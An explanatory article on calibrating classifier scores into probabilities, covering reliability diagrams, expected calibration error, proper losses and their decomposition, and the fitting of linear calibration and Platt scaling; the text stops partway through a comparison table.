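# Calibrating classifier probabilities by minimising a loss: Platt scaling, linear calibration, histogram binning and isotonic regression, and their limits

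## Scores, held-out data and what it means for a probability to be calibrated

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers also give each case a score, written s, which is supposed to be higher when the event being predicted is more likely. People who act on scores tend to read them as probabilities, taking 0.8 to mean an 80% chance. Calibration means checking whether the scores can be read this way and correcting them where they can't.

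The problem is older than machine learning. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, comparing the stated chance of rain with how often it rained. Modern classifiers are still often poorly calibrated, according to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 2,000 pairings of a dataset with a trained model. It cites earlier findings of miscalibration in models ranging from boosted decision trees to deep neural networks.

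### Why a score need not be a probability

Some scores do not lie between 0 and 1. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and its score is the signed distance of a case from that boundary, which could be −3 or 7. Other scores look like probabilities but are distorted because the classifier relies on an assumption that the data violate.

Naive Bayes is the standard example of a poorly calibrated classifier. It combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class. Suppose the two classes are equally common and one feature favours the event by four to one. The correct probability is 0.8. If the dataset also contains a duplicate of that feature, naive Bayes multiplies the odds again, to sixteen to one, and the score rises to 0.94 although the duplicate adds no information. A third copy raises it to 0.98. *Probability calibration*,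 in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, shows this effect on a dataset with two redundant features, where the scores pile up near 0 and 1. A classifier whose scores are too extreme in this way is overconfident. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, tend to be underconfident. The average can be 0 only if every tree outputs 0, and 1 only if every tree outputs 1, so scores near either end are rare.

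The harm from overconfidence is easiest to see when money is at stake. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, used a charity's records of past donors, 95,412 for training and 96,367 for testing. About 5% of these people gave again when the charity wrote to them. A letter cost 68 cents, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded 68 cents. For someone whose gift would likely be ten dollars, the probability had to exceed 0.068. The charity therefore needed accurate probabilities, because ranking people by how likely they were to give would not show who was above the threshold.

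Naive Bayes ranked the donors well, but treating its scores as probabilities earned a profit of only $9,531 on the test records, less than the $10,560 from writing to everybody. Zadrozny and Elkan then sorted the training cases by score, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and used the actual share of donors in each group as the probability of donating for anyone whose score fell in that group. This raised the profit to $14,642 without changing the classifier or, apart from ties within groups, the order of the donors.

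### Calibrated, accurate, well ranked

Let y be the outcome, 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that someone reports for a case. The reported probabilities are calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] = p \quad \text{for every value of } p \text{ that is reported.}$$

Because y is either 0 or 1, its average within a group is the share of cases in which the event occurs. Calibration therefore requires the event to occur in 80% of all cases with a reported probability of 0.8. This definition applies to groups, so one dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain. It takes many days with that forecast to show that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

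With three or more classes, the definition has several versions of different strength. The weakest keeps the two-outcome form by considering only the class with the highest probability and setting y to 1 if that class is correct. Silva Filho and colleagues call this version confidence calibration and warn that it requires much less than a match for every class at once.

Calibration neither implies high accuracy or good ranking nor follows from either, though it is easy to confuse with them. Accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly once a threshold, usually 0.5, has turned scores into decisions. Ranking is good when cases with outcome 1 have higher scores than cases with outcome 0.

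A classifier that reports 5% for every person on the charity's list is perfectly calibrated if one in twenty gives. But it is useless for telling likely donors from unlikely ones, because it only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Accuracy can be just as misleading on such data. When Zadrozny and Elkan ran C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, with its usual simplification step, it produced a single-leaf tree that was 95% accurate but predicted that nobody would give.

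A classifier that gives 0.51 to every case where the event will occur and 0.49 to every other case has a perfect ranking and perfect accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. But its probabilities are badly calibrated, because the event always occurs at 0.51 and never at 0.49. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so we can't tell from a good ranking whether the scores are on the right scale. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) lists some reasons a score that still ranks well can drift off scale, including that the classifier may have learned from a different population or that conditions may have changed since.

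Calibration is useful when the costs of errors change. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the best rule is to act when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. A user with calibrated probabilities can recalculate this threshold whenever the costs change, rather than having to search for a new one each time, as with miscalibrated probabilities.

### The true calibration function and the reliability diagram

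For any score there is a frequency with which the event actually occurs among cases with that score. This defines the true calibration function,

$$c(s) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s].$$

Scores used as probabilities are calibrated exactly when c(s) = s for every score s that occurs. A worked example in Silva Filho and colleagues' survey has ten cases. Four have a score of 0.9 for the first class, and three of those belong to it, so c(0.9) = 0.75. The other six have a score of 0.6, and only one belongs to the class, so c(0.6) is about 0.17. Both scores are too high, 0.9 by 0.15 and 0.6 by about 0.43.

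The function c averages over everything that the score leaves out. In the same example, two of the six cases with score 0.6 have features that give the event a probability of 0.5, and the other four have features that rule it out. The value 0.17 is the average probability across the six cases, but it is wrong for each individual case.

Except in toy examples, most scores occur only once, so we can't read c directly off the data and usually group nearby scores into bins instead. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average reported probability. Calibrated probabilities lie along the diagonal. In Hallenbeck's table, rain fell on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) with a forecast between 40% and 49%, so that point sits above the diagonal because the forecast was too low. Overconfidence makes the line of points flatter than the diagonal, because the true frequencies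 are less extreme than the reported probabilities, and underconfidence makes it steeper.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. Berta and colleagues credit its popularity partly to the 2015 paper by Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. With N cases in all and $n_b$ of them in bin b,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|,$$

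where $\bar{p}_b$ is the average reported probability in the bin and $\bar{y}_b$ the observed frequency. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a case with thirty predictions in five bins:

| Cases in bin | Average probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

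Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the thirty cases gives an ECE of 0.1873. More than half of that comes from the fourth bin, where the probabilities average 0.77 and the event occurs in two of seven cases.

Like calibration itself, ECE does not measure how well the scores separate the classes, so always reporting the base rate gives an ECE of 0. ECE also depends on the bins. If all thirty cases go into one bin, gaps in opposite directions cancel and the ECE drops to about 0.09. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* defines the quantity that ECE estimates without bins, as $\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] - p\bigr|$. This calibration error is an average over the whole population and is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

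### Two losses, and why they reward the truth

A loss is a penalty for a single prediction once the outcome is known, and it needs no bins. Two losses dominate the subject.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. A report of 0.8 contributes $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event occurs and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. If the event occurs in eight of ten such cases, the average is 0.16.

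Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a report of 0.8 has a loss of $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ if the event occurs and $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ if it does not, an average of 0.50 over the same ten cases. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the report is raised to 0.99 for all ten cases, the Brier score goes from 0.16 to 0.20, while log loss nearly doubles, to 0.93. If the report is 0 and the event occurs, the loss is infinite. On the charity data, C4.5 without its simplification step had an infinite log loss on the test records, which a single donor with a score of 0 is enough to cause.

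Both losses are proper, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probability cannot expect to do better by reporting anything else. For squared loss the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability and p the report. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not involve p, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q. The second term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. When q = 0.8 it equals 0.16, the figure from the ten cases above, so a forecaster who gives p = q still has an expected penalty of 0.16. For log loss the expected penalty is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its derivative to zero again gives p = q.

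Replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference |p − y| makes the penalty improper. The expected penalty becomes q + p(1 − 2q). When q is 0.7, this falls steadily as p rises, so the best report is 1 rather than 0.7. In general, the best report is 1 when q is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5.

### The calibration map and the held-out set

The classical methods leave the trained classifier unchanged and pass its scores through a function g, the calibration map, so that the reported probability is p = g(s). The ideal map is c, which replaces each score with the true frequency of the event at that score. All cases with the same reported p then come from scores at which the event occurs with frequency p, so the probabilities are calibrated. Since c is unknown, each method chooses g from a limited set of functions, its function class, by minimising a loss on labelled cases. The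 methods need nothing from the classifier except its scores, so they also work when its internals are inaccessible.

The training data are the wrong cases for fitting a calibration map, because the classifier has already adapted to them. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of questions into small groups, called leaves, and scores a new case by the frequency of the event among the training cases in its leaf. The algorithm chooses questions that make the leaves as uniform as possible, so these frequencies drift towards 0 and 1. On the charity's training records, the C4.5 tree without simplification had a Brier score of 0.044, better than the 0.048 from reporting the base rate for everyone. On the test records it scored 0.051, worse than the base rate. (Zadrozny and Elkan's figures are twice as large because they add up the error over both classes.) A calibration map fitted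 to the training scores would have corrected little. According to scikit-learn's guide, such a map gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be.

Calibration therefore uses a held-out set of labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier. Holding these cases back leaves the classifier with less data to learn from. Cross-validation reduces this problem by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. Very simple classifiers can be an exception to the rule. Zadrozny and Elkan used the full training set both to train naive Bayes and to group its scores, because they judged that this classifier did not need separate subsets. Their results support this choice, as the classifier's Brier score was 0.050 on the training records and 0.051 on the test records.

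### Where the four methods come from

Linear calibration, the oldest of the four methods, comes from economics. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, regressed actual values of quantities such as national product on forecasts of them, and treated the fitted line as a correction to the forecasts. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would mean that no correction was needed. Linear calibration fits the same kind of line to a classifier's scores. Support vector machines do not supply probabilities, so Platt (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve with two parameters to their outputs to obtain them. This is Platt scaling. Histogram binning is the grouping method that Zadrozny and Elkan tried on the charity data in 2001. A year later Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, proposed isotonic regression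 for any classifier that ranks cases. This statistical technique dates from the 1950s and assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises.

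## Why minimising a loss should produce calibrated probabilities

Linear calibration, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression all solve the same kind of problem. Suppose the held-out set has n cases, with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for a method's function class and $\ell(y,p)$ for the loss from reporting p when the outcome is y. Each method chooses the map

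$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(y_i,\,g(s_i)\bigr).$$

For each map g in the class, we replace every held-out score with the value g gives it and average the losses. The map with the lowest average loss is ĝ, and a new case with score s gets the probability ĝ(s).

The simplest function class contains only constant maps, which give every case the same probability. Under squared loss, the best constant is the base rate of the held-out cases. The four classical methods use larger classes of maps. Van der Laan and van der Laan write all four as minimisations of a loss on labelled data. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) likewise treats binning, isotonic regression and a logistic map as three choices of function class.

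| Method | Maps in the class | Loss | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear calibration | $a s + b$ | Squared | 2 |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(a s + b)$, or $\sigma(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s) + b)$ if s is already a probability | Log | 2 |
| Histogram binning | Constant within each of K fixed bins | Squared | K |
| Isotonic regression | Any function that never falls as s rises | Squared | No fixed number; at most one value per distinct score |

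Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ is its inverse. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the two-parameter logistic map "temperature scaling", but Berta and colleagues use that name in their benchmark for a version with $b$ fixed at 0.

The methods' function classes overlap, but they can't be ordered so that each contains the one before. Isotonic regression can choose any function that never falls, including every rising line and every rising S-curve. Histogram binning lets the probability fall from one bin to the next, which isotonic regression does not allow, but the probability can change only at bin edges fixed in advance.

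The identity map, which leaves every score unchanged, is available to both linear calibration (as the line with a = 1 and b = 0) and isotonic regression (as a non-decreasing function). Since the minimiser does at least as well as every other map in its class, neither method can have a higher squared loss on the held-out cases than the raw scores. The same holds for log loss when Platt scaling works on logit(s), because a = 1 and b = 0 give back s. Histogram binning has no such guarantee, because a step function cannot reproduce scores that vary within a bin.

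Allowing a larger class of maps can only lower the minimum loss on the held-out cases, but the map that reaches that minimum can do worse on new cases. Suppose no two held-out cases share a score, and the event has a frequency of 0.8 at every score. If every function is allowed, the best map gives 1 to each score where the event occurred and 0 to each of the others, so its held-out loss is exactly 0. If each new case then takes the value of the nearest held-out score, the map gives 1 to about 80% of new cases and 0 to the rest, regardless of their outcomes. Its Brier score on new cases is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with 0.16 for a map that always gives 0.8.

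### The best map when any map is allowed

That failure happens because each score has only one outcome. With unlimited labelled cases, the averages become expected values and the unrestricted minimiser is the true calibration function c(s).

A map g gives all cases with the same score s the same probability, g(s). The event occurs in a fraction c(s) of these cases. Because the loss is proper, no probability has a lower expected loss on them than c(s). The value of g at one score doesn't constrain its value at another, so we can choose the best value for each score separately. This gives g(s) = c(s) everywhere, and these probabilities are calibrated.

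*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any proper loss and any number of classes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) had shown much the same for weather forecasts. Among all forecasts that can be computed from a given forecast, the actual frequency of the event given that forecast has the best average score.

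The loss determines whether c is the only best map. A loss is strictly proper if reporting any probability other than the true one gives a higher expected loss. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. The error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all lead to the same decision, which is wrong 30% of the time. Minimising the error rate therefore shows only which side of 0.5 a probability lies on.

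### A test for calibration

The same reasoning yields a test for any set of reported probabilities, however someone produced them. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, state it as follows. For a strictly proper loss, the reported probabilities p are calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,p)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k(p))]$$

for every function k that takes probabilities to probabilities. In other words, no relabelling of the reports lowers the expected loss.

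To prove the first direction, suppose that p is calibrated and consider the cases with p = v. The event occurs in a fraction v of them and the loss is proper, so replacing v with k(v) cannot lower their expected loss. Averaging over v gives the inequality.

Suppose that p is not calibrated. Then for some reported values v, which together cover a positive share of cases, the event's actual frequency differs from v. Let k(v) be the actual frequency at each v. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing v with k(v) lowers the loss wherever the two differ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. So k lowers the overall loss, and the inequality fails.

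Błasiok and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of exactly this claim. The closest result they cite, by Foster and Vohra in 1998, is for squared loss and allows k to change only one reported value at a time. They also prove an approximate version for predictors that are close to calibrated.

Passing the test does not require a low loss. Someone who reports the base rate for every case passes, because relabelling can only replace that constant with another, and every other constant gives a higher loss. The test also applies only to the cases over which the expected loss is taken. A decision tree whose leaves report training frequencies, like the C4.5 tree on the charity's records, passes on its training data because no relabelling of the leaves can lower the loss there. It can still fail on new cases.

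The claim covers every function k, whereas logistic regression minimises log loss only among S-curves applied to a weighted sum of the features. Some function outside that class may lower the loss further, and then the predictions are miscalibrated. Directly minimising log loss therefore doesn't guarantee that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions, although this is a common belief, and Błasiok and colleagues cite scikit-learn's guide as claiming it.

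Their counterexample has a single feature x and two equally common classes. Cases with outcome 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and cases with outcome 1 from −1 to 3. The true frequency of outcome 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. If we treat x as a score, fitting a logistic regression to it is the same calculation as Platt scaling. The best-fitting S-curve has a slope parameter of about 1.45. It gives a probability of 0.67 at x = 0.5, where half the cases have outcome 1, and 0.90 at x = 1.5, where all of them do.

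The constant 0.5 also belongs to this class (with a = b = 0) and is calibrated. But its expected log loss is 0.69, against 0.42 for the S-curve, so minimising the loss selects the miscalibrated S-curve over the calibrated constant. The staircase is also calibrated and would have a loss of 0.35, but no S-curve can match it.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

The counterexample suggests that a loss measures something besides calibration. For the Brier score, a short derivation separates the two. Let $r=\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]$ be the actual frequency of the event among cases given probability p. The expected squared loss for an event with true probability q was $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. Among the cases given p, the frequency r takes the place of q. Averaging over all values of p gives

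$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-r)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

The calibration error in this formula squares the gaps, while ECE takes their absolute values. The calibration error is zero only when the probabilities are calibrated. The refinement error is zero when all cases given the same probability have the same outcome. It is highest when r equals the base rate for every p, which means the predictions do not separate the outcomes at all.

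Berta and colleagues' early-stopping paper traces this split to Sanders in 1963. Bröcker credits DeGroot and Fienberg with extending it in 1982 to every proper loss with two outcomes, and his paper covers any finite number of outcomes. For log loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $r\ln\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$, replaces the squared gap, and the entropy, $-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, replaces r(1 − r).

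Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of all cases, and the event occurs in 70% of them. It assigns 0.3 to the other half, and the event occurs in 30% of those.

| Cases | Reported p | Frequency r | $(p-r)^2$ | $r(1-r)$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Second half | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All | | | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

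A map that sends 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.3 unchanged removes the calibration error of 0.02 and lowers the Brier score to 0.21. Log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Remapping the new probabilities can't lower either loss further, because they are calibrated.

Predicting 0.5 for both groups would also produce calibrated probabilities, since the event occurs in half of all cases. But the refinement error would rise to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so would the Brier score, which was 0.23 for the miscalibrated original. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to judge forecasters, recommends the Brier score over the calibration score because anyone can make the calibration score as small as they like, even without any expertise.

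The refinement error depends only on which cases share a reported probability. An injective map keeps different scores different, so it leaves this error unchanged. A map that merges scores raises it by the variance of the true frequencies within each merged group, which here is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Because no map can lower the refinement error, any fall in expected loss from applying a map must come from a smaller calibration error, as Berta and colleagues point out in their benchmark.

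If we group cases by their original score instead of by the reported probability, the same derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(g(s)-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g(s)-c(s))^2] + \mathbb{E}[c(s)(1-c(s))].$$

The last term does not involve g, so minimising the expected squared loss over a function class means finding the map in that class closest to c, with more weight on scores that occur often. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives this identity for any proper loss, with the loss's own measure of distance in place of the squared difference.

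### Five premises

A method that works from n held-out cases and a limited class can miss c for two reasons. Write L(g) for the expected squared loss of a map g on new cases, and g* for the map in the class with the lowest L. Then the distance between the fitted map and c is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat g(s)-c(s))^2] = \underbrace{L(\hat g)-L(g^*)}_{\text{from limited data}} + \underbrace{L(g^*)-L(c)}_{\text{from a limited class}}.$$

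If both terms are small, the calibration error is small too. This error averages the differences between ĝ(s) and c(s) over all cases with the same reported probability before squaring, so positive and negative differences cancel. In histogram binning they can cancel completely. With unlimited data, each bin's value equals the frequency of the event in that bin, so the probabilities are calibrated even if c varies a good deal inside the bin.

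The argument that minimising a loss on held-out data yields calibrated probabilities, and that these are the probabilities a user wants, depends on five premises.

1. The function class contains c, or its best map errs harmlessly, as the bins do. If this is false, some miscalibration remains however many held-out cases there are.
2. The held-out set is large enough for its minimiser to do well on new cases. If this is false, the fitted map follows accidents of the held-out outcomes, and its low loss does not carry over.
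3. Lowering the loss and improving calibration are the same aim. If this is false, the map with the lower loss can be the worse calibrated one, like the S-curve beside the constant 0.5.
4. The score carries all the information that the user needs the probability to reflect. If this is false, a probability can be right on average for everyone with a given score and wrong for groups that the user could have told apart.
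5. The held-out cases resemble the cases met in use. If this is false, the event may occur at a different frequency for the same score, and the map reproduces frequencies that no longer hold.

Theoretical treatments often assume the fifth premise. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for instance, take the held-out cases to be independent draws from the same distribution on which they define calibration. If the class contained c and the data were unlimited, the minimiser would be c itself and the third premise would be redundant. The premise matters because real calibrators don't reach c exactly, and of two maps, the one closer to c overall can still have the larger calibration error.

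The first two premises are hard to satisfy together. Enlarging the class brings its best map closer to c but makes that map harder to identify from a given number of cases. The map that memorised its outcomes doubled the Brier score, even though its class was certain to contain c. Berta and colleagues, in the early-stopping paper, recommend a small class that comes as close as possible to c, but such a class is hard to choose when c is unknown. Van der Laan and van der Laan base the choice on the amount of data. When labelled cases are few, they expect a map with two parameters to be more stable than histogram binning or isotonic regression, although a straight line cannot correct a curved distortion.

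## Linear calibration and Platt scaling: maps with two parameters

Linear calibration and Platt scaling each fit only two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b. Linear calibration always gives a straight line, and Platt scaling an S-curve, whatever the shape of the true calibration function c(s).

### Fitting a line

Linear calibration reports p = as + b and chooses a and b by least squares:

$$(\hat a,\hat b)=\arg\min_{a,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-a s_i-b\bigr)^2 .$$

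At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and a are both zero. Writing $p_i$ for the fitted probability $\hat a s_i+\hat b$, this means

$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i s_i\,(y_i-p_i)=0 .$$

The difference $y_i-p_i$ is the residual of case i. Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},\qquad \hat b=\bar y-\hat a\,\bar s .$$

For outcomes of 0 and 1, the covariance equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ times the difference between the average scores of the two classes. The line is therefore steep when these averages are far apart, and flat when the scores vary widely for other reasons.

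In the ten cases from Silva Filho and colleagues' survey, the observed frequencies were 0.75 at a score of 0.9 and 0.17 at a score of 0.6. The fitted line, p = 1.94s − 1, matches both exactly. Two parameters can always match the frequencies at two scores, but generally not at three.

The same line assigns a probability of −0.03 to a new case with a score of 0.5. Mincer and Zarnowitz did not face this problem, because national product has no upper limit of 1. The usual repair is to replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The repaired map can assign a probability of 0 to an event that occurs, which makes the log loss infinite.

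### Fitting an S-curve

Platt scaling keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1 by passing the line through the logistic curve:

$$p=\sigma(as+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}} .$$

Platt's formula, which scikit-learn's guide also uses, is $1/(1+e^{Af+B})$ for a score f, so A and B have the opposite signs to a and b.

Solving the formula for as + b gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=as+b .$$

The left side is the log-odds of the event. The Platt scaling family therefore contains the true calibration function exactly when the log-odds of c(s) increase linearly with the score. This depends on how the scores are distributed within each class, because by Bayes' rule the log-odds at a score s are the log-odds of the base rate plus $\ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$, where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of the scores among cases with outcome 1 and outcome 0.

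Platt, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, chose the S-curve after looking at the scores of support vector machines, whose densities within each class appeared to be exponential. The logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line, and so is the difference between two such logarithms. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, derive the same curve from normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Suppose the scores of the two classes have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same variance v. The terms in $s^2$ cancel, leaving a straight line with slope

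$$a=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}.$$

If the classes are equally common and their scores have means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the slope is 2 and the intercept is 0. A score of 1 then maps to a probability of σ(2), or 0.88.

With unequal variances, the $s^2$ terms do not cancel. The log-odds then follow a parabola, so beyond some point a higher score means a lower probability. Some researchers before Platt had estimated probabilities by fitting a separate bell curve to each class, and Platt objected that this could produce such reversals. An S-curve avoids them but can't fit unequal variances exactly. According to the scikit-learn guide, this can be a problem when one class is much rarer than the other.

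To find the best a and b, we need the derivative of the log loss. Let t = as + b. Substituting p = σ(t) into the loss of a single case and simplifying gives

$$-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)=\ln(1+e^{t})-y\,t .$$

The derivative of the right side with respect to t is p − y. Since t changes by s when a increases by 1, and by 1 when b does, setting the total derivatives to zero again gives

$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i s_i\,(y_i-p_i)=0 .$$

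These are the same equations as for the line, but p is now a logistic curve, so they have no closed-form solution and we have to find a and b numerically. The equations depend on pairing the logistic curve with log loss. With squared loss, the derivative would multiply each residual by p(1 − p), and the residuals would no longer have to add up to zero.

### What the two equations guarantee

The equation for b makes the reported probabilities on the held-out cases add up to the number of events, which is useful to someone who only needs a total. If the charity fitted either map to 10,000 past donors of whom 500 gave again, the probabilities would sum to 500. The scikit-learn guide calls this the balance property of logistic regression and notes that it holds when the fit includes no penalty on large parameters.

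Under the equation for a, the residuals are also uncorrelated with the score. This rules out a linear trend in which the map is too low for high scores and too high for low ones.

Calibration requires much more. Reported probabilities are calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,h(p)\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every bounded function } h .$$

To see why, let r be the frequency of the event among cases assigned probability p. The expectation equals $\mathbb{E}[(r-p)\,h(p)]$, which is zero for every h when r = p. If the probabilities are not calibrated, choosing h(p) = r − p makes the expectation $\mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2]$, which is positive.

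Linear calibration satisfies this equation on the held-out cases for h(p) = 1, h(p) = p and combinations of the two. Platt scaling satisfies it for a constant and the log-odds of p. Neither method is guaranteed to satisfy it for other functions. Van der Laan and van der Laan therefore describe linear calibration as calibrated only over straight-line transformations, meaning that no further change of slope or intercept can lower the squared loss on the labelled cases.

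Probabilities can pass both tests and still be wrong at every reported value. Suppose a third of the cases fall in each row below.

| Reported p | Actual frequency r | r − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The gaps add up to zero, and so do the gaps multiplied by p, which are 0.02, −0.10 and 0.08. The log-odds of the three reports are −1.39, 0 and 1.39, so the gaps multiplied by the log-odds also add up to zero. Fitting a new line to these probabilities, or a new S-curve to their log-odds, would therefore leave them unchanged. Yet the expected calibration error is 0.13, and cases with a reported probability of 0.5 have the same chance of the event as cases with a reported probability of 0.2.

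### Softened targets and the search for a and b

When the held-out scores separate the outcomes perfectly, no finite slope a minimises log loss. Suppose every case with outcome 1 has a score above 2 and every other case has a score below 1. An S-curve centred at 1.5 has a lower loss the steeper it is, and the loss approaches 0 as a goes to infinity. In the limit, the map jumps from 0 to 1 at 1.5, and a small sample can't justify that much certainty.

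Platt avoided this by replacing the outcomes 1 and 0 with softer targets. If the held-out set contains $N_+$ cases with outcome 1 and $N_-$ with outcome 0, the targets are

$$t_+=\frac{N_++1}{N_++2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_-=\frac{1}{N_-+2}.$$

With 10 cases of outcome 1 and 90 of outcome 0, the targets are 0.917 and 0.011. The formulas come from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, which treats every rate of occurrence as equally likely before any data are seen. Under this prior, an event that has occurred ten times out of ten has a probability of 11/12 of occurring next time. Each case's loss is now lowest at a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the best slope is finite. The targets approach 1 and 0 as the held-out set grows, so the softening matters mainly when one class has few cases.

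Softening slightly disturbs the balance property, because the probabilities now add up to the sum of the targets instead of the number of events. That sum differs from the number of events by

$$\frac{N_-}{N_-+2}-\frac{N_+}{N_++2},$$

which is always smaller than one case. In the example, the probabilities add up to 10.14 instead of 10.

Platt also had to decide which scores to fit the S-curve to. Training a support vector machine places some training cases exactly on its margins, at scores of 1 and −1, but new cases do not cluster there. Platt therefore considered setting aside 30% of the data for fitting the curve, or using three-fold cross-validation.

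Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, found several faults in the program that Platt published to find the two parameters. Its search rule came from a method for least-squares problems and did not always converge. A bug made it use the same target for every case when it calculated the loss. It also computed 1 − p by subtraction, which a computer rounds to 0 when p is very close to 1, and it replaced the resulting logarithm of 0 with −200.

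Lin and colleagues proved that the loss is convex in a and b, and strictly convex unless all the scores are equal. Any local minimum a search finds is therefore a global minimum. They replaced Platt's search with Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to propose each step, and halved any step that did not lower the loss enough. They also calculated the loss as $\ln(1+e^t)-y\,t$, or an equivalent form for large t, which avoids the subtraction.

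They compared the new program with a corrected version of Platt's on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On the first dataset, both programs reached an average total loss of 107.78. On the second, Platt's program averaged 589 numerical overflows per problem and ended with a loss of 158.62, while the new program had no overflows and ended with a loss of 157.83. LIBSVM, a software library for support vector machines, adopted the new program.

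### What goes into the S-curve

Platt designed his method for scores that can take any value. If a classifier already reports probabilities, the method can be applied either to those probabilities or to their log-odds. This choice determines which maps are available, as it does for two related methods, one with fewer parameters and one with more.

| Method | Map | Parameters | Can leave probabilities unchanged? |
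|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on raw scores | $\sigma(as+b)$, any real s | 2 | Not applicable |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | $\sigma(as+b)$, s from 0 to 1 | 2 | No |
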